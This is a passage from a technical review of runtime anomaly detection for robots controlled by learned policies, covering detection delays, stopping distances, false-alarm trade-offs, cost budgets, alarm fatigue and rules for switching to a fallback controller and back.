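$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much anomalous scores differ from normal ones. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to language models and explains the bound in terms of evidence. Each reading after the change supplies $D$ units of evidence on average, and the detector has to collect $\ln\gamma$ units.

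For a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations, $D = \mu^2/2$. A shift of one gives $15.1/0.5$, or about 30 steps, during which the robot travels 6 metres. A shift of two gives $15.1/2$, or about 8 steps and 1.5 metres. These are first-order approximations, which become accurate only when false alarms are very rare. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation and found that the delay grew with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, at the rate the formula predicts.

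The full budget for the robot, using average detection delays, is:

| Stage | Shift of one | Shift of two |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first reading | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Collecting further readings | 5.8 m | 1.3 m |
| Computing, switching and brake response | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Braking | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Total | 7.4 m | 2.9 m |

With only 1 metre of free space, the robot could drive at no more than about 0.9 metres per second, even if every anomaly shifted the score by two standard deviations.

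#### Averages and deadlines

A robot that allows only for the average delay will often be too late. In the example, about one anomaly in ten takes more than 45 steps to detect for a shift of one, and more than about 12 steps for a shift of two. Allowing for 12 steps raises the total distance for a shift of two from 2.9 to 3.8 metres.

*OT-DETECT* (2026), which studies attacks on computer-controlled machines, directly derives a limit of this kind on the number of readings the detector needs to raise an alarm with a chosen probability. The limit rises with the threshold and with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of missing the deadline. If the deadline is too short, no threshold can satisfy both this limit and the limit on false alarms.

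The assumption of independent scores matters at least as much. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, random errors add up faster, and a detector tuned for a shift of one would raise a false alarm every few minutes instead of every 100 hours. Restoring the original rate requires a threshold about three times as high, which increases the detection distance from 6 to about 18 metres. Engineers therefore have to check the threshold on long recordings of normal operation, and the formula is mainly useful for comparing designs.

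### What lower speed, faster sensors and better scores buy

The next table changes one part of the example at a time and gives the total distance, including braking.

| Change | Shift of one | Shift of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 m | 2.9 m |
| Speed of 1 metre per second | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 20 readings a second | 4.6 m | 2.2 m |
| One false alarm per hour | 5.6 m | 2.4 m |
| A score that shifts twice as much | 2.9 m | 1.8 m |

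Halving the robot's speed more than halves its total stopping distance, because the braking distance falls to a quarter. This requires no new equipment, but the robot is slower all the time.

A faster sensor helps only if the extra readings contain new information. Two images taken 0.05 seconds apart through a dirty lens have almost the same error, so the second adds little evidence. A faster sensor also produces more scores per hour, so the threshold must be slightly higher to keep false alarms to one per 100 hours.

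Allowing one false alarm an hour, 100 times as many as before, shortens the detection delay by only 30 percent, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. For weak anomalies, a better score helps more, since doubling the shift that an anomaly causes in the score divides the delay by four. For strong anomalies, braking and the fixed delays soon make up most of the stopping distance.

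Engineers can also vary the threshold during operation. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) argues for this because the damage an attack can do changes over time. The robot could use the lower threshold (one false alarm per hour) only near walls. This would shorten the detection distance there by 0.5 metres for a shift of two and by 1.8 metres for a shift of one. If the robot spends 1 percent of its time near walls, it would add about one false alarm per 100 hours.

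### Voting over several readings

Many robots use a simpler rule called k-of-n voting, which raises an alarm when at least $k$ of the last $n$ readings exceed a threshold. The table compares a single-reading trigger, a rule that requires two high readings in a row, and CUSUM tuned for a shift of two. All three average about one false alarm per 100 hours under the same assumptions as before.

| Shift | Single reading | Two in a row | CUSUM |
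|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54 minutes | 13 minutes | 7.6 s |
| Two | 76 s | 11 s | 0.8 s |
| Four | 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Six | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |

CUSUM has a large advantage for small shifts, but a trigger based on a single reading is fastest for very large ones, such as a distance reading that suddenly jumps by 1.5 metres. A robot can run both, with their thresholds raised slightly so that together they still meet the limit on false alarms.

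Real scores contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, which gives voting an advantage that the table doesn't show. One spurious score of 9 would trigger both the single-reading rule and this CUSUM, but not the voting rule. Engineers can give CUSUM similar protection by capping each score before adding it, but large anomalies then take longer to detect.

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector for a small Khepera robot with wheel encoders, a laser range finder and an indoor positioning system. The detector compares the sensors with each other and with the robot's expected motion. To keep a bump in the floor from setting it off, it uses voting, requiring two positive tests in a row for a sensor attack and three out of six for an attack on the wheels.

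The average delay was 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for wheel attacks. A cut laser cable was among the fastest to detect, at 0.23 seconds, and a jammed wheel was the slowest, at 0.76. The robot moved at about 0.05 metres per second, so it travelled less than 4 centimetres before each alarm. At 2 metres per second, it would travel 1.5 metres in 0.76 seconds. The false-positive rate was 0.86 percent of time steps, thousands of times higher than in the worked example, although many of the errors occurred just as an attack began or ended.

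### Delays measured on robots

On a robot with a camera, computing the score can take longer than any other part of the budget except the manoeuvre. *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) measured this on a Duckiebot, a small teaching robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. A neural network scored the camera images, and a single high score stopped the motors. The researchers drove the robot towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away in 40 runs.

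The robot stopped in time in 35 runs and hit the obstacle in five. In all five collisions, the camera had captured an image that scored high enough before the impact, but the network finished processing it too late. The network took a median of 0.54 seconds per image and up to 1.33 seconds in the runs that ended in a collision. Passing images and motor commands between programs took very little time by comparison. The camera delivered 30 images a second, but the robot discarded those that arrived while the network was busy, so the detector received only about two a second.

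The threshold was also so low that one in five normal images would have exceeded it, or about one false alarm every 3 seconds if the images were independent. A higher threshold would have made the robot stop later. Yuhas and colleagues suggested that a lower speed might prevent collisions, but did not test this.

*Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a later demonstration with a faster computer and an operating system modified for more predictable timing. A Duckiebot stopped when the experimenters dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The detector always responded within 0.8 seconds, and the lane-keeping program still met its own deadlines. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would still travel 1.6 metres in that time. Because the computer had also changed, the result does not show how much the operating system contributed.

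The detector can also slow down the system it protects. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied a car whose object detector and anomaly detector share one processor. A larger anomaly detector can be more accurate, but it may miss its own deadline or make the object detector miss one. They chose the settings of both detectors together, counting a late answer as no answer. This reduced the modelled risk by up to 42.3 percent compared with the object detector alone, without increasing average processor use. The model treats successive images as independent, so it does not cover detectors that accumulate evidence across images.

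Papers on recent monitors for robots that run large neural networks report short computing times, often on powerful hardware. *ReAP* (2026) takes 9.7 milliseconds to check an observation and 81 milliseconds to check a planned action, including 67 milliseconds to run the policy itself. In the tests on real robots, its alarms were only recorded, not used to stop the robot.

*Foresight* (2026) takes 183 milliseconds to run on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. It runs once per plan, which in one configuration means every 16 control steps. On a robot with 10 control steps a second, an anomaly could go unchecked for up to 1.6 seconds, a far longer delay than the computation itself.

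Even when a detector computes its score quickly, the score may take a long time to cross its threshold. In the lander simulations of Mittag and colleagues, the detector that ranked anomalies best was on average the slowest to raise an alarm. A useful delay measurement therefore runs from the start of the anomaly to the completed stop, and includes the slowest runs as well as the average.

### Acting before the alarm

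A robot can slow down at a lower warning threshold and switch to the fallback only at the alarm threshold. Suppose the operators accept a needless slowdown every 10 minutes. The robot brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, once the sum reaches the warning threshold, and fully after the alarm. The total distance falls from 7.4 to about 5.8 metres for a shift of one, and from 2.9 to about 2.6 metres for a shift of two. Early slowing helps most with weak anomalies, because the time between the warning and the alarm is longer.

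Fast but inaccurate scores are better suited to such warnings than to emergency stops. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores for robot policies, one of which detects failures early but less accurately than the other. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in simulation. On two sets of tasks, the faster monitor raised alarms before the failure had begun in 29 to 38 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 21 percent for a slower one. A brief slowdown does little harm in such cases, but an unnecessary handover may end the task.

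Slowing down can also weaken the evidence of a fault. For example, the transition score for a frozen distance sensor falls from 16 to 4 when the robot slows from 2 metres per second to 1. The sum could then shrink, and the robot would speed up again with the sensor still frozen. To prevent this, the robot can stay at the lower speed until another measurement, such as a wheel count or a second sensor's reading, agrees with the suspect one.

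While the evidence builds up, the robot also has to preserve the information its fallback will need. A detector that needs eight steps cannot meet the deadline of Fallback-Safe MPC, so by the time of the alarm the planner may have replaced its last good fallback plan with several based on false positions. CUSUM can partly remedy this, because the last step at which its sum was zero is an estimate of when the anomaly began. If the robot has stored its position estimate from that step, it can add the movement measured by its wheels since then and plan a stop from the result. The fallback then starts from a better position estimate, but a safe stopping place may no longer be within reach unless the planner has kept one available throughout the detection delay.

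## Weighing false alarms against missed anomalies

Even a detector that raises alarms in time can do more harm than good, because the robot also acts on false alarms. To decide whether the robot should act on an alarm, engineers need to know how likely the alarm is to be true, what the fallback would achieve, and how much harm a needless intervention would do.

### Rare anomalies and the base rate

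In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) tested a camera-based detector on a robot arm that reached for a door handle. Their results imply that the detector flagged 79 of 96 anomalous images and 28 of 371 normal ones, so 74 percent of its alarms were true. But a fifth of the test images were anomalous, far more than most robots would encounter in service.

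Suppose that only 1 percent of images are anomalous. Among 10,000 images, the same detector would flag 82 of the 100 anomalous ones and 747 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only 10 percent of its alarms would be true. In general, if $q$ is the share of anomalous images (the base rate), $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate per image, the probability that an alarm is true is

$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{q(1-m)}{q(1-m) + (1-q)f}.$$

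Catching every anomaly would raise the probability that an alarm is true only from 10 to 12 percent. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 7.5 to 0.8 percent.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that when intrusions into a computer network are rare, even a sensitive detector can raise mostly false alarms. In its example, a small network produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 but has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its alarms are true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) points out that car designers face the same problem, because collisions are so rare that most warnings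 from even a sensitive system are false.

An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. With nine false alarms for every true one, acting is worthwhile if the benefit of responding to a true alarm is more than nine times the harm of a needless intervention. After an alarm, the robot arm first paused for 4 to 5 seconds, then moved by about 2 centimetres, and finally restarted from a new position if the anomaly persisted. Many of these interventions were needless, often because the arm's own motion had blurred the image. Yet the arm reached the handle in 15 of 20 runs with the detector and in none of 20 without it. The researchers introduced anomalies in all of these runs, so the comparison doesn't measure how much false alarms would disrupt long periods of normal operation.

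The alarm threshold should therefore depend on how much harm false alarms and misses do. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces this rule to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition in 1957 and 1970, and points out that a system should raise more alarms as the damage from a miss grows. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) calculates the effect for programs that recognise human activities and either act on a prediction or defer to a fallback. With a small penalty for errors, the best threshold on the uncertainty score was 1.0, which means never deferring. It fell to 0.236 when the penalty for an error was 20 times the penalty for deferring.

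The calculation gives every use of the fallback the same fixed cost. In a separate navigation simulation, replacing a fallback that waited with one that drove straight on substantially increased both the costs and the number of collisions. The value of an alarm therefore depends on what the fallback does.

### Comparing interventions from the same state

On a real robot, engineers see what happened after an alarm but not what would have happened without it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, compared the two outcomes in simulation. As a robot arm attempted a task, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then restored saved states and ran the rest of the episode several times with each intervention.

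The experiment tested two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, on the simulated manipulation tasks in LIBERO-Spatial and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds perturbations such as sensor noise. It covered 1,562 episodes, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches from restored states. As a check, the researchers replayed 3,000 restored states under the original conditions, and the robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time.

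They compared a scripted recovery with letting the policy continue. In the recovery, the arm froze, in some cases lowered and opened its gripper, moved back, and then returned control to the policy.

From these branches, the researchers estimated the recoverability horizon, the last saved moment at which at least one available intervention still has a sufficient chance of success:

$$H = \max\big\{\, t : \max_{a} Q(s_t, a) \ge \tau \,\big\}.$$

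Here $s_t$ is the saved state at step $t$, and $Q(s_t, a)$ is the probability that intervention $a$ completes the task before the episode's limit of 220 steps. The required probability $\tau$ was 0.5 in the main analysis. A few lucky branches could make a state look recoverable, so the researchers used a cautious estimate of $Q$, under which a state counted as recoverable only if at least 3 of 4 branches, or 10 of 16, succeeded.

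The table shows how many failed episodes contained at least one recoverable state under each intervention. For the last two rows, the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its actions.

| Policy and tasks | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
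| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

With both interventions available, 34 of the 66 failures in the first row were recoverable. The other 32 were not recoverable at any checkpoint, so even an immediate alarm could not have prevented them with these interventions. The scripted recovery also worsened results for the weakened policy, which often succeeded without intervention.

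Among the 14 failures that were recoverable by continuing, the median horizon was step 44. When the robot later dropped an object, the drop came a median of 34 steps after the horizon, so a detector that waited for the drop would have fired too late for the policy to recover by itself. With scripted recovery also available, the median horizon moved to step 64.

The recoverable period before the horizon can have gaps. In 8 of 20 failures re-examined with 32 branches per state, the chance of success with scripted recovery fell and later rose again. A robot may therefore get another opportunity to recover after its chance of success has fallen.

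### The break-even false-alarm rate

A robot can also respond to an alarm by stopping, resetting the task and starting again. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so a true alarm saves only the time the robot would have spent finishing it. A false alarm makes the robot reset and start again unnecessarily.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived the false-alarm rate at which these costs and savings balance:

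$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\, c_t\, (T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}, \qquad \Delta = 1 + c_t\,(t_{\text{fa}} - \bar T_{s,\text{FA}}).$$

All costs are in units of one reset. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful episodes in which the detector raises an alarm. The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time.

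| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Share of episodes that fail without intervention | 0.1372 |
| $d$ | Share of those failures in which the monitor raises an alarm | 0.879 |
| $c_t$ | Cost of one time step | 0.1/97 |
| $T_f$ | Length of a failed episode | 220 steps |
| $t_d$ | Average time of a true alarm | 133.0 steps |
| $t_{\text{fa}}$ | Average time of a false alarm | 61.9 steps |
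| $\bar T_{s,\text{FA}}$ | Average length that the falsely stopped episodes would have had | 116.0 steps |
| $C_{\text{never}}$ | Expected cost of completing a task without ever intervening | 0.2972 |

To weigh steps against resets, the researchers assume that a typical successful episode, which lasts 97 steps, is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. A true alarm saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. Since the monitor detects 87.9 percent of failures, the average saving per failure is 0.079 resets.

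For a false alarm, $\Delta$ is the cost of the reset minus the time that the interrupted attempt would still have taken, which gives $1 - 0.056 = 0.944$. Adding the cost of completing the task afterwards gives 1.241 resets. The break-even rate is therefore

$$f^* = \frac{0.1372}{0.8628} \cdot \frac{0.0788}{1.241} = 0.0101,$$

or 1.01 percent. The researchers had set the monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but on new episodes the rate was 7.25 percent.

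In 1,000 attempts, this monitor would save the time of about 11 resets, but its 63 false alarms would waste the time of about 78. The net loss is 0.0835 resets per completed task (95 percent confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), averaged over the roughly 800 attempts that still succeed. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the break-even rate was 0.45 percent and the actual rate was 7.04 percent.

A perfect detector, which recognised every failure at the first step ($d = 1$ and $t_d = 0$), could raise only slightly more false alarms before they outweighed its benefit. The limit would be 2.8 to 3.3 percent of successful episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4 percent with $\pi_{0.5}$, depending on when the false alarms came. It is so low because even an entire failed episode wastes only about 0.23 times as much time as a reset takes, much less than one false alarm wastes, and successful episodes are about six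 to eight times as common as failures.

### Detection scores and the value of acting

The same monitors look much better under the usual measures of detection. The researchers evaluated five kinds of monitor in 15 combinations of monitor and test set. Two of the five were based on SAFE, which uses a policy's internal features. They judged each combination on five criteria for accuracy and timing, such as AUROC and the share of alarms that came before the recoverability horizon, and 61 of the 75 verdicts favoured the monitor. But when they tested whether stopping and resetting after an alarm reduced the cost compared with never intervening, none of the 15 verdicts was favourable.

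These tallies are not 75 independent tests, because several criteria measure similar things on the same episodes. A monitor could pass the cost criterion, since an artificial one with access to the outcomes did so on all four test sets.

Episode length explains part of the contrast. Every failure lasted until the 220-step limit, so step count alone separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. When the evaluation covered only the early part of each episode, the AUROC of the simple movement monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

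Thresholds also transferred poorly to new episodes. One SAFE-style monitor, set for a 5 percent false alarm rate, averaged 26.5 percent and added about 0.5 resets to the cost of each completed task. Choosing thresholds to minimise cost had no clear benefit either. In five of eight configurations, the monitor raised no alarms on the test episodes at the chosen threshold.

When alarms triggered the scripted recovery, which carries a smaller penalty than a reset, the extra penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, on the two main test sets, no monitor was demonstrably better than never intervening. Monitors were more useful when failures were common. With the weakened policy, a SAFE-style monitor reduced the penalty in three of six evaluations, by up to 0.043 resets per task on a test set where 34 percent of episodes failed.

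Research on software agents has also found that predicting failure more accurately does not necessarily lead to better interventions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) also compares interventions from the same state. Correcting an agent monitor's probability estimates reduced their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve its decisions. Among cases with a high risk of failure, intervening was best in 46 percent and giving up in 48 percent, and the risk score did not distinguish between them. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect prediction would raise success rates by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent can disrupt its work.

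The robot results come entirely from simulation. All 262 failures were timeouts, so none involved damage or injury, and the researchers themselves chose how much weight to give time and resets. Changing the weight on time did not make the movement monitor worthwhile. Even when the time taken by a typical successful episode counted as half a reset, using the monitor still added the equivalent of 0.055 resets per task. But none of the weights they tried accounted for the harm an accident could cause.

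### When a miss can injure someone

The 2 to 3 percent ceiling does not carry over to robots that can injure people, because a true alarm may then prevent much more than wasted time. If each detected failure also avoids harm worth $h$ resets on average, the break-even rate becomes

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,\big[c_t\,(T_f - t_d) + h\big]}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}.$$

With the values in the table, the movement monitor's actual false-alarm rate of 7.25 percent breaks even at $h = 0.55$. If one detected failure in 1,000 would have injured someone without the alarm, the monitor would be worth using as long as avoiding an injury were worth more than about 550 resets. If a reset takes a minute, that is about nine hours of work, and most people would consider an injury far worse.

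This argument works only if the alarm comes early enough to prevent the injury. For the robot that needs 1 metre to stop before a wall, the recoverability horizon for braking is the moment when the wall is 1 metre away. The movement monitor's average true alarm came at step 133, long after most of the measured horizons. Those horizons are for completing a task, so we cannot tell from them how many injuries such an alarm could prevent.

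The fallback can also cause injuries, for example by stopping a car in a traffic lane. If there are nine false alarms for every true one, and each unnecessary fallback is a ninth as dangerous as a missed anomaly, the false alarms cancel the entire benefit, even if the fallback works perfectly after every true alarm. High stakes therefore justify a lower alarm threshold only when the fallback is much safer than continuing through an anomaly.

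### The miss rate that a cost budget allows

For a constrained agent, the cost budget sets a limit on missed anomalies. Suppose an agent has a budget of 25 per episode and an average cost of 20 in normal operation. Anomalies occur in 5 percent of episodes. Each missed anomaly adds 200 to the cost, and a detected one adds nothing because the fallback takes over in time. With a miss rate of $m$, and ignoring discounting, the agent stays within its budget if

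$$20 + 0.05 \times 200 \times m \le 25,$$

so the detector may miss up to 50 percent of anomalies. If the normal cost is 24, the limit falls to 10 percent. In general, the highest tolerable miss rate is

$$m_{\max} = \frac{b - c_0}{q\,h},$$

where $b$ is the budget, $c_0$ the normal cost, $q$ now the share of episodes with an anomaly, and $h$ the added cost of a miss. Late alarms count as misses here.

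| Normal cost | Anomalies in 5% of episodes | Anomalies in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 22 | 30% | 15% |
| 24 | 10% | 5% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because the best policy can use up its entire budget, as Liu and colleagues showed, leaving no room for missed anomalies. Engineers can leave room for them by training the agent with a lower budget than it must meet in service. In the example, an agent trained with a budget of 24 can use a detector that misses 10 percent of anomalies, but it gives up some reward.

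This calculation omits false alarms because it assumes the fallback has no safety cost. False alarms still reduce the reward because the robot does less useful work. Engineers can therefore choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that keep the miss rate below the limit. If stopping also has a safety cost, false alarms use up part of the budget. At a normal cost of 24, needless stops that occur in 10 percent of episodes, each with a safety cost of 2, would add an average of 0.2 per episode and reduce the tolerable miss rate from 10 to 8 percent.

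The average cost can stay within the budget even when some episodes far exceed it. With a normal cost of 20 and a miss rate of 50 percent, one episode in 40 has a cost of about 220, almost nine times the budget. This may be acceptable if the cost is the number of seconds spent outside a marked zone. But if a cost of 220 means that the robot has hit somebody, the designers need a separate limit on the probability of such episodes.

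### Alarms that people switch off

All these calculations assume that the detector stays on. In April 2016, three fishermen drowned off Scotland when their boat, the *Louisa*, flooded. The crew had turned off the boat's flooding alarm because false alarms kept waking them, according to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*.

Hospital staff also silence, disable or ignore alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80 to 99 percent of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant. Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that false alarms occur partly because designers set thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible.

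People may also react to false alarms when they should do nothing. *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007) tested 40 drivers in a simulator. The drivers correctly took no action after 98.3 percent of false warnings when three quarters of all warnings were true, but after only 60.7 percent when a quarter were true. For warnings about a car approaching fast from behind, the share of correct responses fell from 86 to 58 percent, although the simulator could not classify a fifth of the responses to these warnings.

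Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite simulator studies in which warnings helped drivers brake sooner even though more than 20 percent were false. Studies have often found that false alarms damage trust more than misses do, but *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most of these studies used difficult detection tasks. One study found that the two kinds of error had similar effects on trust when people could easily see both.

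A robot that switches to its fallback automatically does not need an operator to respond to each alarm. However, an operator who is tired of needless stops, which robots in service do make (see "Evidence from aircraft, cars and robots in service"), may raise the threshold or disable the detector. If the detector is off in a share $s$ of episodes, the actual miss rate is

$$m_{\text{actual}} = s + (1-s)\,m.$$

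Suppose the constrained agent has a normal cost of 24, and engineers choose a sensitive detector that misses 5 percent of anomalies. If its false alarms lead operators to switch it off in 10 percent of episodes, the actual miss rate is 14.5 percent and the average cost rises to 25.45, which exceeds the budget. A detector that misses 8 percent but always stays on keeps the cost at 24.8. Engineers therefore have to estimate how operators will respond to a given number of false alarms to determine which threshold is safer.

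Alerts that account for the robot's ability to recover can reduce the burden on its supervisor. In a user study in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervised a robot while they classified objects. A learned policy sent alerts mostly when the robot was unlikely to recover by itself. It produced fewer alerts than a fixed threshold, reduced the participants' workload and improved overall performance. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the two, and a short study cannot show whether they would leave the alerts on for months.

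## Switching to the fallback and back

The switching logic needs rules for when to switch to the fallback and when to return to the learned policy. Returning quickly limits the harm from a false alarm, but a robot that returns too early runs the learned policy while the fault persists.

### From the alarm to the return

A typical switch has four stages:

1. The switching logic latches the alarm, which means that the robot stays in fallback mode even if the next anomaly score is low.
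2. The fallback controller takes over without a sudden jump in the motor commands.
3. The fallback keeps control for a minimum time.
4. The learned policy takes over again only when the robot meets stated conditions.

Latching matters because a score can fall while the fault persists. The Kalman filter's residual, for example, falls when the filter adapts to false readings, so without a latch the alarm would end while the readings were just as wrong. The delivery robot's algorithm in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* stores a variable that marks fallback mode, and only the test for returning can reset it.

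A sudden change of command can make a robot skid or tip over. One remedy is to move gradually from the last command to the fallback's, but the robot then needs more distance to stop. If the robot from the earlier examples builds up its braking force over 0.2 seconds, it needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second instead of 1 metre.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead mixes the two controllers' outputs, using weights that change during operation. A mixed command has the form

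$$u = (1-\sigma)\,u_{\text{learned}} + \sigma\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad 0 \le \sigma \le 1 .$$

Jäger and colleagues point out that the two controllers' commands can cancel each other when mixed. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal mix sends the robot straight into it. Mixing is especially risky after a sensor alarm, because part of the command still comes from a policy that uses the suspect readings.

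*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* bases the minimum time in fallback on recordings of how long the fallback takes to bring the robot back to its path from different states. A fixed time has to cover slow recoveries, so it is longer than necessary after most alarms. Jäger and colleagues therefore let the robot switch back to its normal controller as soon as its state is close enough to the path.

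### Chattering and separate thresholds

If the robot switches to the fallback and back at the same threshold, an anomaly score that hovers around it makes the robot switch repeatedly. This chattering causes jerky movements and wears out the motors. It can also make the robot unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

Using separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and back, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents most of this. The table applies two rules to the same sequence of scores. Under the first rule, the fallback is in control whenever the score is above 5. Under the second, it takes over when the score exceeds 5 and returns control after three scores in a row below 2.

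| Step | Score | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | Learned policy | Learned policy |
| 2 | 5.4 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 3 | 4.6 | Learned policy | Fallback |
| 4 | 5.2 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 5 | 4.8 | Learned policy | Fallback |
| 6 | 5.3 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 7 | 3.0 | Learned policy | Fallback |
| 8 | 1.8 | Learned policy | Fallback |
| 9 | 1.5 | Learned policy | Fallback |
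| 10 | 1.2 | Learned policy | Learned policy |

The first rule switches six times and the second only twice. At 10 readings a second, the second rule returns control 0.3 seconds later than the first.

The same idea works for triggers that use the robot's state. On the pendulum built by Nesti and colleagues, the switching logic uses $x^\top P x$, the distance measure from the region-of-attraction test, as an instability index. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and gives up control when the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from balance, the pendulum must return to about a third of its distance at takeover before the fallback gives up control.

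### Designs with and without a return

In the original Simplex designs, the complex controller stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). Fallback-Safe MPC doesn't switch back either, and the robot stays in the recovery region. Staying in the fallback is the safest choice after a real fault, but it means that every false alarm ends the task.

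*SOTER* returns control automatically once the state is well inside the safe set. Its decision module runs once every $\Delta$ seconds and applies two rules:

- If the learned or other unverified controller is in charge, switch to the fallback when any possible sequence of commands could make the robot unsafe within $2\Delta$.
- If the fallback is in charge, return control when the state lies in a smaller set, from which no sequence of commands could make the robot unsafe within $2\Delta$.

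The look-ahead is two periods long because the next check comes only after one period, and the fallback then needs time to act. After a return, the unverified controller keeps control for at least one period, which alone does little to prevent chattering. In *SOTER*'s drone experiment, the boundaries for leaving and returning coincided, so the rules would have allowed a switch at every check. Designers can allow the return from a smaller set of states, but the slower fallback then stays in control longer.

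With only the unverified controller, which could cause collisions, the drone took 10 seconds to fly a short simulated course. It took 24 seconds with only the fallback, and 14 seconds with *SOTER* switching between the two. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the unverified controllers flew the drone more than 96 percent of the time. The fallbacks prevented 109 potential failures, but the drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the fallback program in time.

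Phan and colleagues wanted to correct the learned policy before it regained control, so that it would not repeat its mistake. While the fallback drives, the policy runs in "shadow mode", in which it proposes commands that the robot does not execute. A simulation predicts what each command would have done in the next time step. If the fallback could not have recovered from the result, the command gets a large penalty, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

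They propose two rules for returning control to the policy. The switching logic can simulate the policy for several steps and return control if it would not trigger the fallback again, or it can wait until the robot is far enough from the switching boundary. Their simulated rover, which must reach a target among 12 obstacles, uses the second rule. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The policy regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

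The rover switched to its fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested each version of the policy alone from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates | Runs that would have triggered the fallback | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
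| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Even 3 million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the policy had made mistakes.

The second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback turns the pump off, since a controller cannot take back an excessive dose. The researchers deliberately undertrained the first policy, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. The rover test is more informative because the first pancreas policy had so much room to improve.

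### Returning after a sensor anomaly

After a bad command, the switching logic can use the sensors to check whether the robot is safe again. This check is less reliable after a sensor anomaly because it depends on the sensor that failed, and the fallback may make that sensor look healthy while it is still faulty.

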